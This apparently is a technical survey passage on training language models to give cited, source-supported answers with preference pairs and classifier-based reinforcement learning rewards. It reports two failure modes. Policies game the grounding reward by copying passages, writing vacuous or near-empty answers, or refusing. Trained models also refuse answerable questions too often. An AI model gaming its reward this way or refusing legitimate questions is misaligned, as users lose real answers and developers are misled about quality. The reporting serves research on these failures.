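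If the five-sentence answer is rejected, training on whole answers makes its four good sentences less likely along with the bad one. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by using sentence labels to train only on the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. A developer who scores citations sentence by sentence already has these labels.

Ranking answers by support alone is also too narrow, because a vague answer can be fully supported. The developer can require the chosen answer to be at least as correct as the rejected one, or combine several imperfect measures, as *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) does for summaries. Existing human preferences can conflict with support, as when annotators rated YouChat the most useful even though its answers were poorly supported. *Reducing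 Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses yes-or-no factuality labels to correct pairs whose preferred answer is less factual.

### Teaching the model to decline

Ranked pairs can also teach a model to decline when the passages don't answer the question. For such a question, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one is an attempt to answer.

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, built pairs of this kind. They call the method Trust-Align:

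1. Combine about 10,000 questions with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages, giving about 70,000 inputs.
2. Label a question as answerable if the passages support at least one fact from its reference answer.
3. For answerable questions, have GPT-4 write the chosen answer from the reference facts and their citations. For the others, use a standard refusal.
4. Have a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B answer all the inputs, and look for errors. It made about 41,000 faulty responses, including 13,067 attempts to answer unanswerable questions and 8,786 refusals of answerable ones.
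5. Rank the faulty responses by severity and use the worst half as rejected answers, which leaves 19,000 pairs.

The table compares supervised fine-tuning alone with DPO for Llama-3-8B.

| Dataset | Questions answerable | Answered, fine-tuning | Answered, DPO | Citation F1, fine-tuning | Citation F1, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64.3% | 69.0% | 56.4% | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| QAMPARI | 29.5% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 48.0 | 58.8 |
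| ELI5 | 20.7% | 23.6% | 15.5% | 46.9 | 50.2 |

Across nine models and three datasets, DPO gave the higher citation F1 in 25 of 27 comparisons. But the DPO version of Llama-3-8B answered fewer questions than it could have on all three datasets, which can inflate citation scores. Before training, the same model answered only 1.5% of the ASQA questions when prompted with examples, yet its citation F1 was 86.5.

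The tendency to decline questions was stronger on ExpertQA, which wasn't in the training data. The reported scores imply that about 31% of its questions were answerable. The DPO version of Llama-3-8B answered 16% of them, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B only 7%.

Leaving out the refusals causes the opposite problem. When Song and colleagues removed all unanswerable questions from the training data, Llama-3-8B answered every ASQA question, and its citation F1 fell from 88.3 to 81.4. Its correctness score rose from 53.9 to 56.5 because that measure gives higher scores to models that always answer. A developer who ranks answers by both correctness and support therefore needs to score refusals separately.

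### Pairs that differ only in their citations

If the chosen and rejected answers differ only in their citations, the model can learn only about citations. *PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai et al., 2024) uses such pairs in the last of its three DPO stages. The first two stages compare whole answers. One pairs a complete answer with an incomplete one that the model wrote with some useful passages hidden. The other adds four irrelevant or misleading passages to the input and rejects answers that become incomplete as a result.

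In the citation stage, TRUE's T5 checks the citations in the model's answer. If a sentence's citations don't support it, a program tries other combinations of passages until one passes the T5's check, then removes any passages that aren't needed. In the resulting training pair, the input includes the answer up to the faulty citation, the corrected citation is the chosen continuation, and the original citation is the rejected one. For the sentence about the 767 goals, for example, the model would learn to prefer [1] to [2].

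Like CaLF's swapped passages, this can't correct the wrong name in that sentence. Five passages can also be combined in 31 ways, and the T5 may accept an unsupported sentence with any one of them.

The full procedure raised citation recall by 49.8 points, citation precision by 39.6 and correctness by 14.0, averaged over three Llama models and four datasets. These gains include an initial round of supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers, so DPO accounts for only part of them. The same T5 model produced both the training labels and the citation scores.

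A3, the method that builds questions from passages, needs no ranking. Wang and colleagues use the answers that passed their filter as the chosen answers, and make rejected versions by adding random citations, removing correct citations or replacing them with others. They make more rejected answers by having a language model answer from irrelevant passages alone, which teaches the model being trained to ignore such passages.

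Deliberately spoiling an answer, for example by removing a citation, is easy and usually, but not always, makes it worse. If two passages each support a sentence, removing one citation leaves the sentence fully supported, and training on the pair teaches the model to avoid a valid answer. Checking the spoiled version with the classifier would catch many of these cases.

The table shows the effect on ELI5. The last two columns give the share of expected claims that the answers contained.

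| Model | Citation recall, fine-tuned | Citation recall, then DPO | Claims, fine-tuned | Claims, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.6 | 44.7 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 41.6 | 42.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4 | 48.8 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 | 60.7 | 8.6 | 6.0 |

Citations improved for every model, but the answers contained fewer of the expected claims. Mistral gained most in citation recall and lost almost a third of its claims. It may have learned to leave out what it couldn't easily cite. The trade-off didn't appear on ASQA, where Mistral's citation recall rose from 76.8 to 84.4 and its correctness rose slightly, from 31.4 to 31.7. Adding more pairs helped up to about 9,000, after which the gains were small.

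### Ranked pairs compared with reinforcement learning

Tamo and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning on heart diagnoses. Each model read a patient's record and gave five ranked diagnoses with reasons. For the DPO version, called faithful DPO (fDPO), eight models answered for each of 3,700 training patients. A medical NLI model scored how well the record supported the reasons. For each patient, the best-supported response became the chosen one and the worst-supported the rejected one if their scores differed by at least 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, which left 2,292 pairs. In the reinforcement learning version, each model wrote its own responses during training and received a reward for correct diagnoses and for grounding.

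The table gives results for 1,000 other patients. Grounding is the average NLI score for the top three diagnoses, multiplied by 100, and F1 measures how well those diagnoses match the recorded ones.

| Model | Grounding, untrained | Grounding, fDPO | Grounding, RL | F1, untrained | F1, fDPO | F1, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.3 | 62.4 | 77.0 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.4 | 51.4 | 58.9 | 38.2 | 39.7 | 53.9 |
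| Gemma-3-4B | 34.3 | 68.9 | 54.0 | 44.2 | 46.3 | 46.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.5 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37.1 | 62.5 | 46.2 | 52.2 | 53.1 | 54.9 |
| GPT-oss-20B | −2.2 | 14.5 | – | 46.0 | 46.0 | – |

Reinforcement learning scored higher than fDPO on both grounding and F1 for the two Llama models. For Gemma-3-4B and 27B, grounding was 15 and 16 points higher with fDPO, while F1 differed by less than two points. With fDPO, these two models also produced a larger share of diagnoses that were both correct and well supported (47.6% against 42.4% for the 4B model, and 48.5% against 44.4% for the 27B model).

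Tamo and colleagues focus their discussion on Llama-3.2-3B, where reinforcement learning looks best. They argue that fDPO made this model's correct diagnoses better supported mainly by reducing the number of correct diagnoses. But their figures imply that the share of diagnoses that were correct rose slightly, from about 44% to 46%, and the share of all diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 37.9%.

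The comparison can't show which training method is better, because the two versions were also trained on different data. The fDPO pairs mix answers from eight models, so a small model may have learned partly by imitating larger ones. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a version with pairs from a single model. That would separate the effect of ranking from that of imitation, which could have raised or lowered fDPO's scores.

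The fDPO ranking also did not account for correctness, so a well-argued wrong diagnosis could rank above a correct one with weaker reasons. This probably explains much of the F1 gap on the Llama models. When Tamo and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning but without the grounding reward, F1 was even higher, at 57.5, which suggests that the accuracy gain came from rewarding correct diagnoses.

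A fairer test would sample several answers from one model, rank them by the same combination of correctness and grounding that the reinforcement learning reward uses, and train on pairs from that ranking. Until someone runs that test, the Gemma results are enough reason to try DPO first, since the developer can prepare and inspect the pairs before training.

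## Using the classifier's score as a reinforcement learning reward

The methods described so far collect answers first and train on them afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the classifier scores the policy's newest answers before each update. The scores therefore always apply to the current policy's answers, but the policy may learn from tens of thousands of scores that no person has checked.

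### The training loop

1. The policy reads a question with its passages and samples several answers.
2. The classifier scores each answer, and a formula turns the scores into a reward. The formula can include other things, such as correctness.
3. The training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely.
4. The updated policy answers the next batch of questions.

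A policy that only maximizes the classifier's score can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. In the usual objective, which appears in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), training maximizes the average of

reward − β × [log *p*(*y*) − log *p*_ref(*y*)]

As in DPO, *p* is the policy's probability for the whole answer *y* and *p*_ref is the frozen copy's. The part in square brackets, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the copy. Suppose β is 0.05, and an answer with a reward of 1 has a log probability of −35 under the policy and −40 under the copy. The penalty is 0.25, which lowers the answer's reward to 0.75. An answer with a reward of 0.8 that is equally likely under both models has no penalty,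 so training would favor it. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so a large β also slows the improvements that the developer wants.

The algorithm also needs to know what counts as a good reward for a particular question, since 0.5 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically as large as the policy, to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024, does without that network by comparing several answers to the same question. In the form that Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, set out, each answer gets an advantage:

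advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes four answers, and each answer's reward is the share of its sentences that the classifier accepts. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence accepted | 1 | +1.41 |
| Half accepted | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half accepted | 0.5 | 0 |
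| None accepted | 0 | −1.41 |

Training then makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the last one less likely. The two middle answers have no effect. GRPO also limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising the probability of a token in the first answer stops improving the objective once the token is 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it.

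If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the rewards differ only slightly, dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates the differences. Rewards of 0.90, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.88 give the same advantages as those in the table, although the differences may be only classifier noise. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division, so these advantages would be +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01.

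False positives are especially harmful on questions that the policy can't yet answer. If it writes four unsupported one-sentence answers and the classifier wrongly accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, more than the fully supported answer in the table. With the lenient classifier's false-positive rate of 20% and independent errors, 59% of groups of four unsupported answers would train the policy to favor one unsupported answer over another.

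### An early test on summaries

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) tested this kind of reward, in a method called RLEF, on summaries, which have a source but no citations. The main dataset was XSum, a collection of BBC articles that uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary. Earlier work had found that the rest of the article supported only about 20% of these reference summaries, so they are poor examples of text supported by its source.

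An 11-billion-parameter T5 model first learned to summarize from these references and then trained with PPO-style reinforcement learning. The classifier was another T5 of the same size, from the TRUE study. The reward for a summary *y* was

(1 − α) × log *P*(supported) + α × [log *p*_ref(*y*) − log *p*(*y*)]

The first term is always negative and falls steeply when the classifier is confident that a summary is unsupported. A 0.9 probability that the summary is supported gives −0.11, 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.01 gives −4.6. The second term is the KL penalty.

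Roit and colleagues tried α at 0.1 and 0.2, a small change that has a large effect. Suppose a new version of a summary raises the classifier's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. With α at 0.1, the new version gets a higher reward than the old one until the policy makes it about 200 times as likely as the starting model did. With α at 0.2, it gets a higher reward only until the policy makes it about ten times as likely.

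The table shows the share of summaries that the classifier accepted on the full test set, and the share of human ratings that were positive for support and for coverage of the important information. Three people rated each of 100 summaries.

| Training | Classifier: supported | Raters: supported | Raters: important information | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
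| Filtered reference summaries | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| RLEF, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| RLEF, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

With α at 0.1, the classifier's figure rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29, so the raters saw almost all of the gain. The raters' figures are much lower throughout, but the gap was about 37 points before reinforcement learning and 38 after, so it mostly reflects the raters' strictness. Roit and colleagues told them to answer "no" for any slight deviation. The classifier and raters agree less with α at 0.2, where the classifier's figure rose by 19 points and the raters' by 12, though each rating has a margin of error of about five points.

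RLEF also did much better than filtering with the same classifier. But that filter only removed unsupported reference summaries from the training data, whereas CaLF selects among the model's own samples, so the result doesn't contradict Huang's finding that filtering gave the larger gain.

Some of RLEF's gain came from omitting details or making them vaguer. Roit and colleagues inspected 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict changed during training with α at 0.2, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. For example, an early summary reported two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy's death at a water park, and the later version left out the suspicion of manslaughter. In 13 others, the policy had made a detail vaguer, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. These edits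 are often reasonable, and the raters thought the final summaries covered the important information better. But the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, cut so much that its summaries shrank to half the length of the references.

Other errors survived training because the classifier missed them. Raters judged 39 of the 100 summaries from the best policy to be unsupported. In 28 of these, the policy had added a name, number, place or role that the article didn't contain. One summary described Kevin O'Malley as the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The classifier had accepted most of the 28, perhaps because it relied on background knowledge, so the reward didn't penalize them.

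Roit and colleagues also compared RLEF with a policy that other researchers had trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The classifier accepted 99.4% of RLEF's summaries, 94.6% of the preference-trained policy's, and 94.1% of those from ordinary supervised training. A reward based on general human preference evidently did little to improve how well the source text supported the summaries.

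### Rewarding individual sentences and citations

RLEF gives one reward at the end of a one-sentence summary. A cited answer has several sentences, and a single reward for the whole answer doesn't show the policy which of them was wrong. In the experiments that compared filtering with reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues therefore placed rewards at specific tokens and trained with PPO and a KL penalty:

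- The last token of each sentence gets +0.2 if the cited passages support the sentence, and −0.2 if they don't.
- The closing bracket of each citation gets +0.2 if the citation is relevant, and −0.2 if it isn't.
- The token that ends the answer gets +0.2 for each listed fact that the answer contains and −0.2 for each one it lacks.

If a sentence cites [1] and [2], and [1] alone supports it, the sentence and [1] each receive a reward of 0.2, and the bracket after [2] receives a penalty of 0.2. The policy can then learn to drop [2] and keep the rest.

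Huang and colleagues also trained with the sum of the same rewards, given only at the end of the answer. Citation precision was higher with separate rewards than with the summed reward (72.4 against 70.1 on ASQA, and 51.1 against 49.3 on ELI5), but citation recall hardly differed (76.3 against 75.8 on ASQA, and 51.3 against 51.8 on ELI5). The benefit was small, perhaps because PPO's second network already estimates which parts of an answer lead to a higher reward.

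The trained models also improved on ExpertQA, which wasn't in the training data. The share of supported sentences, measured automatically, rose from 51.3% to 56.2% with reinforcement learning, to 63.5% with filtering and to 66.1% with both. The model trained with both methods wrote 14% fewer sentences than the starting model. The share of factual claims, measured separately, stayed between 83% and 84%, so the training made the answers easier to check but no more accurate.

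Li and Ng adapted GRPO to give feedback on individual sentences without a second network. A language model checks each sentence of the policy's reasoning against the evidence and scores it +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. If a sentence's score and the answer's advantage have opposite signs, the method flips the sign of the advantage for the tokens in that sentence. For example, a contradicted sentence in an answer with an advantage of +1.41 gets −1.41, and an entailed sentence in an answer with a negative advantage gets a positive one.

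This fixes a weakness of ordinary GRPO, which would make the contradicted sentence more likely along with the good ones around it. But a sentence whose claim the evidence doesn't address scores 0 and keeps its answer's advantage. This suits reasoning, where many sentences only connect one step to the next. For cited answers, a developer would probably want to treat a claim missing from the evidence as unsupported.

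### Rewarding correctness and support together

EvidenceRL, the method that Tamo and colleagues compared with DPO on heart diagnoses, adds up three rewards:

reward = 1 × format + 1 × correctness + 2 × grounding

Format is 1 if a program can read the output, and 0 otherwise. Correctness is the share of the predicted diagnoses that match the patient's recorded ones. To compute grounding, the method joins a short description of the patient's complaint to each other part of the record in turn, such as the physical exam or an imaging report. An NLI model then compares the policy's reasoning with each of these texts:

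score = *P*(entailment) − *P*(contradiction)

The method keeps the score furthest from zero, with its sign, and rescales it from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Unlike a supported-or-unsupported verdict, this reward distinguishes a contradicted claim from one the record doesn't mention.

Suppose two of five diagnoses are correct and the reasoning scores +0.6, +0.1 and −0.7 against three parts of the record. The method keeps the score furthest from zero, −0.7, and rescales it to 0.15, so the reward is 1 + 0.4 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.7. If the last score were −0.5, the method would keep the +0.6, and the reward would be 3.0. Keeping only the strongest score lets one relevant section count in a long record, but a modest error by the NLI model can change the reward a lot.

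The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 patients. A prediction counts as supported if its score is above 0.5 and as contradicted if the score is below −0.5.

| Share of predictions | Untrained | EvidenceRL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 31.8% | 61.6% |
| Correct but contradicted by the record | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Wrong and contradicted by the record | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Correct predictions that are supported | 72.5% | 87.5% |

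Most of the improvement in the first row came from better diagnoses. The figures imply that the share of correct predictions rose from about 44% to 70%. If the same proportion of correct predictions had been supported as before, 51% of all predictions would have been both correct and supported. So about 19 of the 30 points came from more accurate diagnoses and 11 from better support.

Tamo and colleagues also trained models without the grounding reward, which shows that reward's effect more directly. F1 again measures how well the models' diagnoses match the recorded ones, and grounding is the average NLI score times 100.

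| Model | F1, untrained | F1, no grounding reward | F1, full reward | Grounding, untrained | Grounding, no grounding reward | Grounding, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.3 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

Training for correctness alone improved grounding somewhat, and adding the grounding reward raised it by a further 12 to 21 points. Tamo and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy as small. That is fair for the Llama model, but Gemma-3-12B lost 4.9 of the 7.7 F1 points it had gained from the correctness reward. A developer who cares equally about accuracy and grounding might try a grounding weight below 2.

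The correctness reward was also an approximation. It compared diagnoses by the similarity of their embeddings, numerical representations of their meaning, because running a language model as a judge would have slowed training. When Tamo and colleagues checked the reward against such a judge, 98.0% of the diagnoses the reward had accepted were correct, but it had missed 42% of the correct ones. Its precision was nearly the same for untrained models (97.2%), so the policies hadn't learned to exploit it. Most of its errors were of the safer kind, failing to reward a correct diagnosis rather than rewarding a wrong one.

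On multiple-choice law questions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were correct and supported rose from 18.8% to 41.0%, while lucky guesses, or correct answers that the evidence contradicted, fell from 12.8% to 4.3%. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error of about nine points, so nearly all of the gain in correct, supported answers came from better support. The test was small. Tamo and colleagues report 173 questions, but their percentages and margins of error fit 117 better.

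The gains on heart diagnoses were smaller but still present when a second NLI model, not used in training, scored the outputs. But EvidenceRL scores reasoning against all the available evidence and doesn't use bracketed citations, so its results are not direct evidence that a policy would learn to cite the right passage. A developer would need a reward like Huang's to train that.

### Checking claims against web pages

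The policy in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* answers from memory, and the reward comes from checking its claims against Google search results. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracts the claims and verifies them. If *F* of an answer's *T* claims are supported, the main reward is

*F* / (*T* + 1) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's answer, otherwise 0)

The first part is close to the share of supported claims, but the added 1 raises the score of answers with more claims. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, and one with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91. The second part, with μ at 0.1, penalizes answers that are accurate but unhelpful.

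The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, without the judge | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, with the judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

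The paper presents this as a success for GRPO over DPO, but the DPO pairs were ranked only by the share of supported claims, so it is fairer to compare DPO with GRPO without the judge. That version of GRPO still beats DPO by about two points on support and six on preference. Adding the judge raises preference by another 11 points but lowers support by 1.6. As in Tamo's comparison, much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning came from rewarding more than one quality.

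Slow scoring is a practical obstacle because the policy can't update until the rewards arrive. The original version of this checker took about two minutes per answer, which would be 267 hours for 8,000 answers scored one after another. Running the searches and model calls in parallel cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or about 11 hours for the same 8,000, but the checker alone occupied 32 H100 GPUs. A small classifier that reads only the supplied passages needs far less compute.

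The final tests used the original checker, which runs on different models. Human evaluation confirmed RLEF's gain, but no one verified any of the answers behind this 23-point gain.

### Rewards for search and research agents

A search agent decides what to search for, often over several rounds, before it answers. Developers often reward such agents only for a correct final answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested whether this also makes their citations more faithful by measuring how often a model post-rationalizes, meaning it cites a passage that didn't produce the sentence. For the agents Search-R1 and ReSearch on four datasets, the rate differed from the base model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 points, and every 95% interval included zero. There is no sign that rewarding only correct answers improves citations, though some of the intervals are too wide to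 rule out a modest effect.

Several newer methods therefore reward the citations directly, usually with a large language model as the judge. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains an agent that writes long research answers. The judge scores each cited claim 1 if the citation fully supports it, 0.5 if it partially supports it and 0 if it doesn't support it, and the reward combines recall and precision into an F1 score. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge classifies it as not needing one, which avoids penalizing greetings and transitions. Training also rewards the agent for the share of its citations that point to a source it retrieved. A program can check this without a judge, so discouraging invented references this way takes little compute.

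Rewarding recall alone would encourage an agent to cite every page it retrieves, because if one of twenty pages supports a claim, citing all twenty gives full recall. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the judge scores from 0 to 1 how completely the cited documents cover the steps needed to reach the answer, and assigns a penalty of up to 1 for irrelevant citations. The coverage score has a weight of 3, and the outcome reward, which applies to both correct answers and refusals, has a weight of 2.

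The effect of such a penalty depends on the judge's instructions. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a cited source counts as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement, which is even looser than the method's definition of full support. An agent trained with this reward may learn to avoid unrelated sources, but the reward gives it little incentive to find one that supports the whole claim.

Citation rewards seem to work best alongside a reward for the correct answer. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) combined the two to train agents that answer multi-step questions. Their citation reward checks whether the agent covers the steps, cites evidence for them and connects the evidence to the answer. On several benchmarks, agents trained with both rewards outperformed agents rewarded only for correct answers. They also took fewer shortcuts, such as guessing the answer without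 establishing each step.

### Rewards without a classifier

If a dataset already identifies the evidence for each question, a program can compute the reward. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, trained models to quote the supporting sentences before answering, or to warn that the passages are insufficient. The reward builds up in stages:

- Output in the wrong format scores 0.
- Output in the right format scores 0.5, even if the model answers when it should warn, or the reverse.
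- A correct warning scores 1.5.
- A correct decision to answer scores 1.5 plus a bonus for word overlap with the known evidence and the known answer.

The overlap measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It would work poorly on ordinary cited sentences, since the first Messi sentence shares nearly all its words with a correct one. It works better here because the evidence is meant to be a quotation and the answer is short. If the correct answer is "Pelé", "Messi" has no overlap with it.

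The training questions came from QASPER, which is about research papers, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Half of the training examples lacked the necessary evidence. Zhao and colleagues dropped the KL penalty. The table shows the share of correct answers when the evidence was present and the share of warnings when it wasn't, according to a language model judge.

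| Model and dataset | Correct answers, untrained | Correct answers, trained | Warnings, untrained | Warnings, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% | 74.3% | 42.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% | 91.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QASPER | 70.6% | 70.1% | 30.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 44.6% |

On QASPER, both models learned to warn much more often with little loss of correct answers. But on HotpotQA, the Llama model refused most questions before training and answered too many afterward. Zhao and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Trust-Align, the DPO method that teaches refusals. On QASPER, it declined 97.6% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 9.7% of the answerable ones, which fits the earlier evidence that this method makes models too cautious on unfamiliar data.

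GRACE needed only about 2,000 to 2,600 training questions, but each required an answer and marked evidence, which most datasets lack. The reward also counts valid evidence as wrong if the dataset doesn't list it.

Scientific papers offer another source of labels, because their authors have already chosen citations. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a citation from a passage and had an agent search for the missing paper. The reward was 1 if the agent selected that paper and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen3-4B on only 350 passages, using GRPO with a KL penalty, raised its accuracy on 299 test passages from 49.4% to 59.8%. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, reached 72.0% without this training, so choosing a larger model helped more than the training did.

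This reward has no classifier for the agent to exploit, but it only measures whether the agent finds the paper that was originally cited. Authors sometimes cite papers that don't support their claims, so the agent can earn the full reward for finding one of these papers and nothing for finding a different paper with better evidence. Choi and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to find the intended source, with a separate check of whether it supports the claim.

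## How models learn to raise the score without better grounding

A model can raise a classifier's score without getting better at supporting what it writes. RLEF's policies did this partly by dropping details from their summaries. Pham and colleagues studied the problem in longer answers. Their models read one to five passages and had to answer in their own words, without citation markers. The reward was the share of sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted as supported by the passages. During training, the policies raised this share without improving grounding by copying sentences from the passages, writing less, writing vacuous sentences or refusing to answer.

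### Why copying raises the reward

A sentence taken word for word from a passage is nearly always supported. Pham and colleagues detect copying by comparing every run of five consecutive words in the answer with the passages. They count a word as copied if it belongs to a run that also appears in the passages, and a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are copied.

Suppose a share *r* of an answer's sentences are copied. The classifier accepts a share *s*_c of these and a share *s*_a of the authored ones. Copied sentences then contribute *r* × *s*_c to the reward and authored sentences contribute (1 − *r*) × *s*_a, so

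reward = *r* × *s*_c + (1 − *r*) × *s*_a = *s*_a + *r* × (*s*_c − *s*_a)

If the classifier accepts 85% of the sentences the model writes itself and 97% of those it copies, an answer with 40% copied sentences gets a reward of 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.97 = 0.898. Raising the copied share to 75% lifts the reward to 0.94. The model's own sentences are no more reliable than before, and an answer of the same length contains fewer than half as many of them.

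In answers from the four untrained models, the classifier rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and dataset. For Qwen3.5-9B on ELI5, it rejected 23.9% of authored sentences and 3.0% of copied ones.

The human labels mentioned earlier, which cover 131,087 sentences, show the same gap, so it isn't mainly a fault in the classifier. Even a perfect classifier would reward copying, because 13.7% of the tenth of those sentences with the least copying had errors, compared with 0.6% of the tenth with the most.

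The bias also affects sentences below the copying threshold. When Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences by similarity to a passage sentence, the classifier accepted 91.4% of the most similar third and 74.8% of the least similar third. Simply picking the highest-scoring of eight sampled answers increased copying for every model and dataset.

### What training on the support share produced

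The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA after several kinds of training with this score. "Copied" is the share of words that match the passages, and "vacuous" is the share of supported authored sentences that the classifier also accepts when given only the question. Exact match measures how many of ASQA's short reference answers appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Reward | Copied | Words per answer | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
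|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO came close to the maximum reward, but its answers lost most of their content. By the end, 81.0% of them contained no authored sentence. The answers had shrunk within the first quarter of training, so stopping a little early would not have avoided the problem.

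A second classifier would not have revealed it either. MiniCheck-Flan-T5, which was not used in training, accepted 82.5% of authored sentences before training and 96.1% of those that remained afterward, so a developer who looked only at support would have concluded that training had worked.

Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of 99.8 with very little copying. Its answers averaged under eight words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

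### How the penalties shift the problem

The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but the policy refused more than twice as often and wrote shorter, emptier answers. The reason is in the objective. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

*p*_ref(*y*) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a mostly copied answer, with a reward of 1.0, and one in its own words, with a reward of 0.9. With the penalty weight β at 0.04, the value used in these experiments, the best policy makes the copied answer about 12 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.4, it would be only 1.3 times as likely. But the stronger penalty would equally weaken the incentive for better grounding, since a real improvement that raised the reward by the same 0.1 would also gain only a factor of 1.3.

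The copy penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied words from the reward. Pham and colleagues set λ to the gap between *s*_c and *s*_a measured on the model's own training answers, 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B, so that copying would no longer raise the reward. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the policy then declined 64.5% of the questions, typically by stating that the passages don't contain the answer. Such statements have no copied text to penalize, and the classifier must have accepted most of them, because the reward stayed at 92.0. Many of the refusals were wrong. Across all the models and datasets, the policies trained this way refused 3,821 times, and in 47.2% of those cases a judge model found that the passages answered the question at least in part.

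DPO also increased copying, though much less than plain GRPO. Pairing answers whose shares of copied text differed by at most two percentage points reduced this increase but did not eliminate it, perhaps because better-supported answers also tend to stay closer to the passages in ways the five-word test misses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) likewise found that correcting for a single feature, length, did not stop quality from falling as DPO-style training continued.

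### Paying only for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues propose a method called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which changes what GRPO rewards and what it compares. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- **Copy:** fewer than half of its words match the passages.
- **Vacuity:** the classifier doesn't accept it when given the question instead of the passages.
- **Support:** the classifier accepts it when given the passages.

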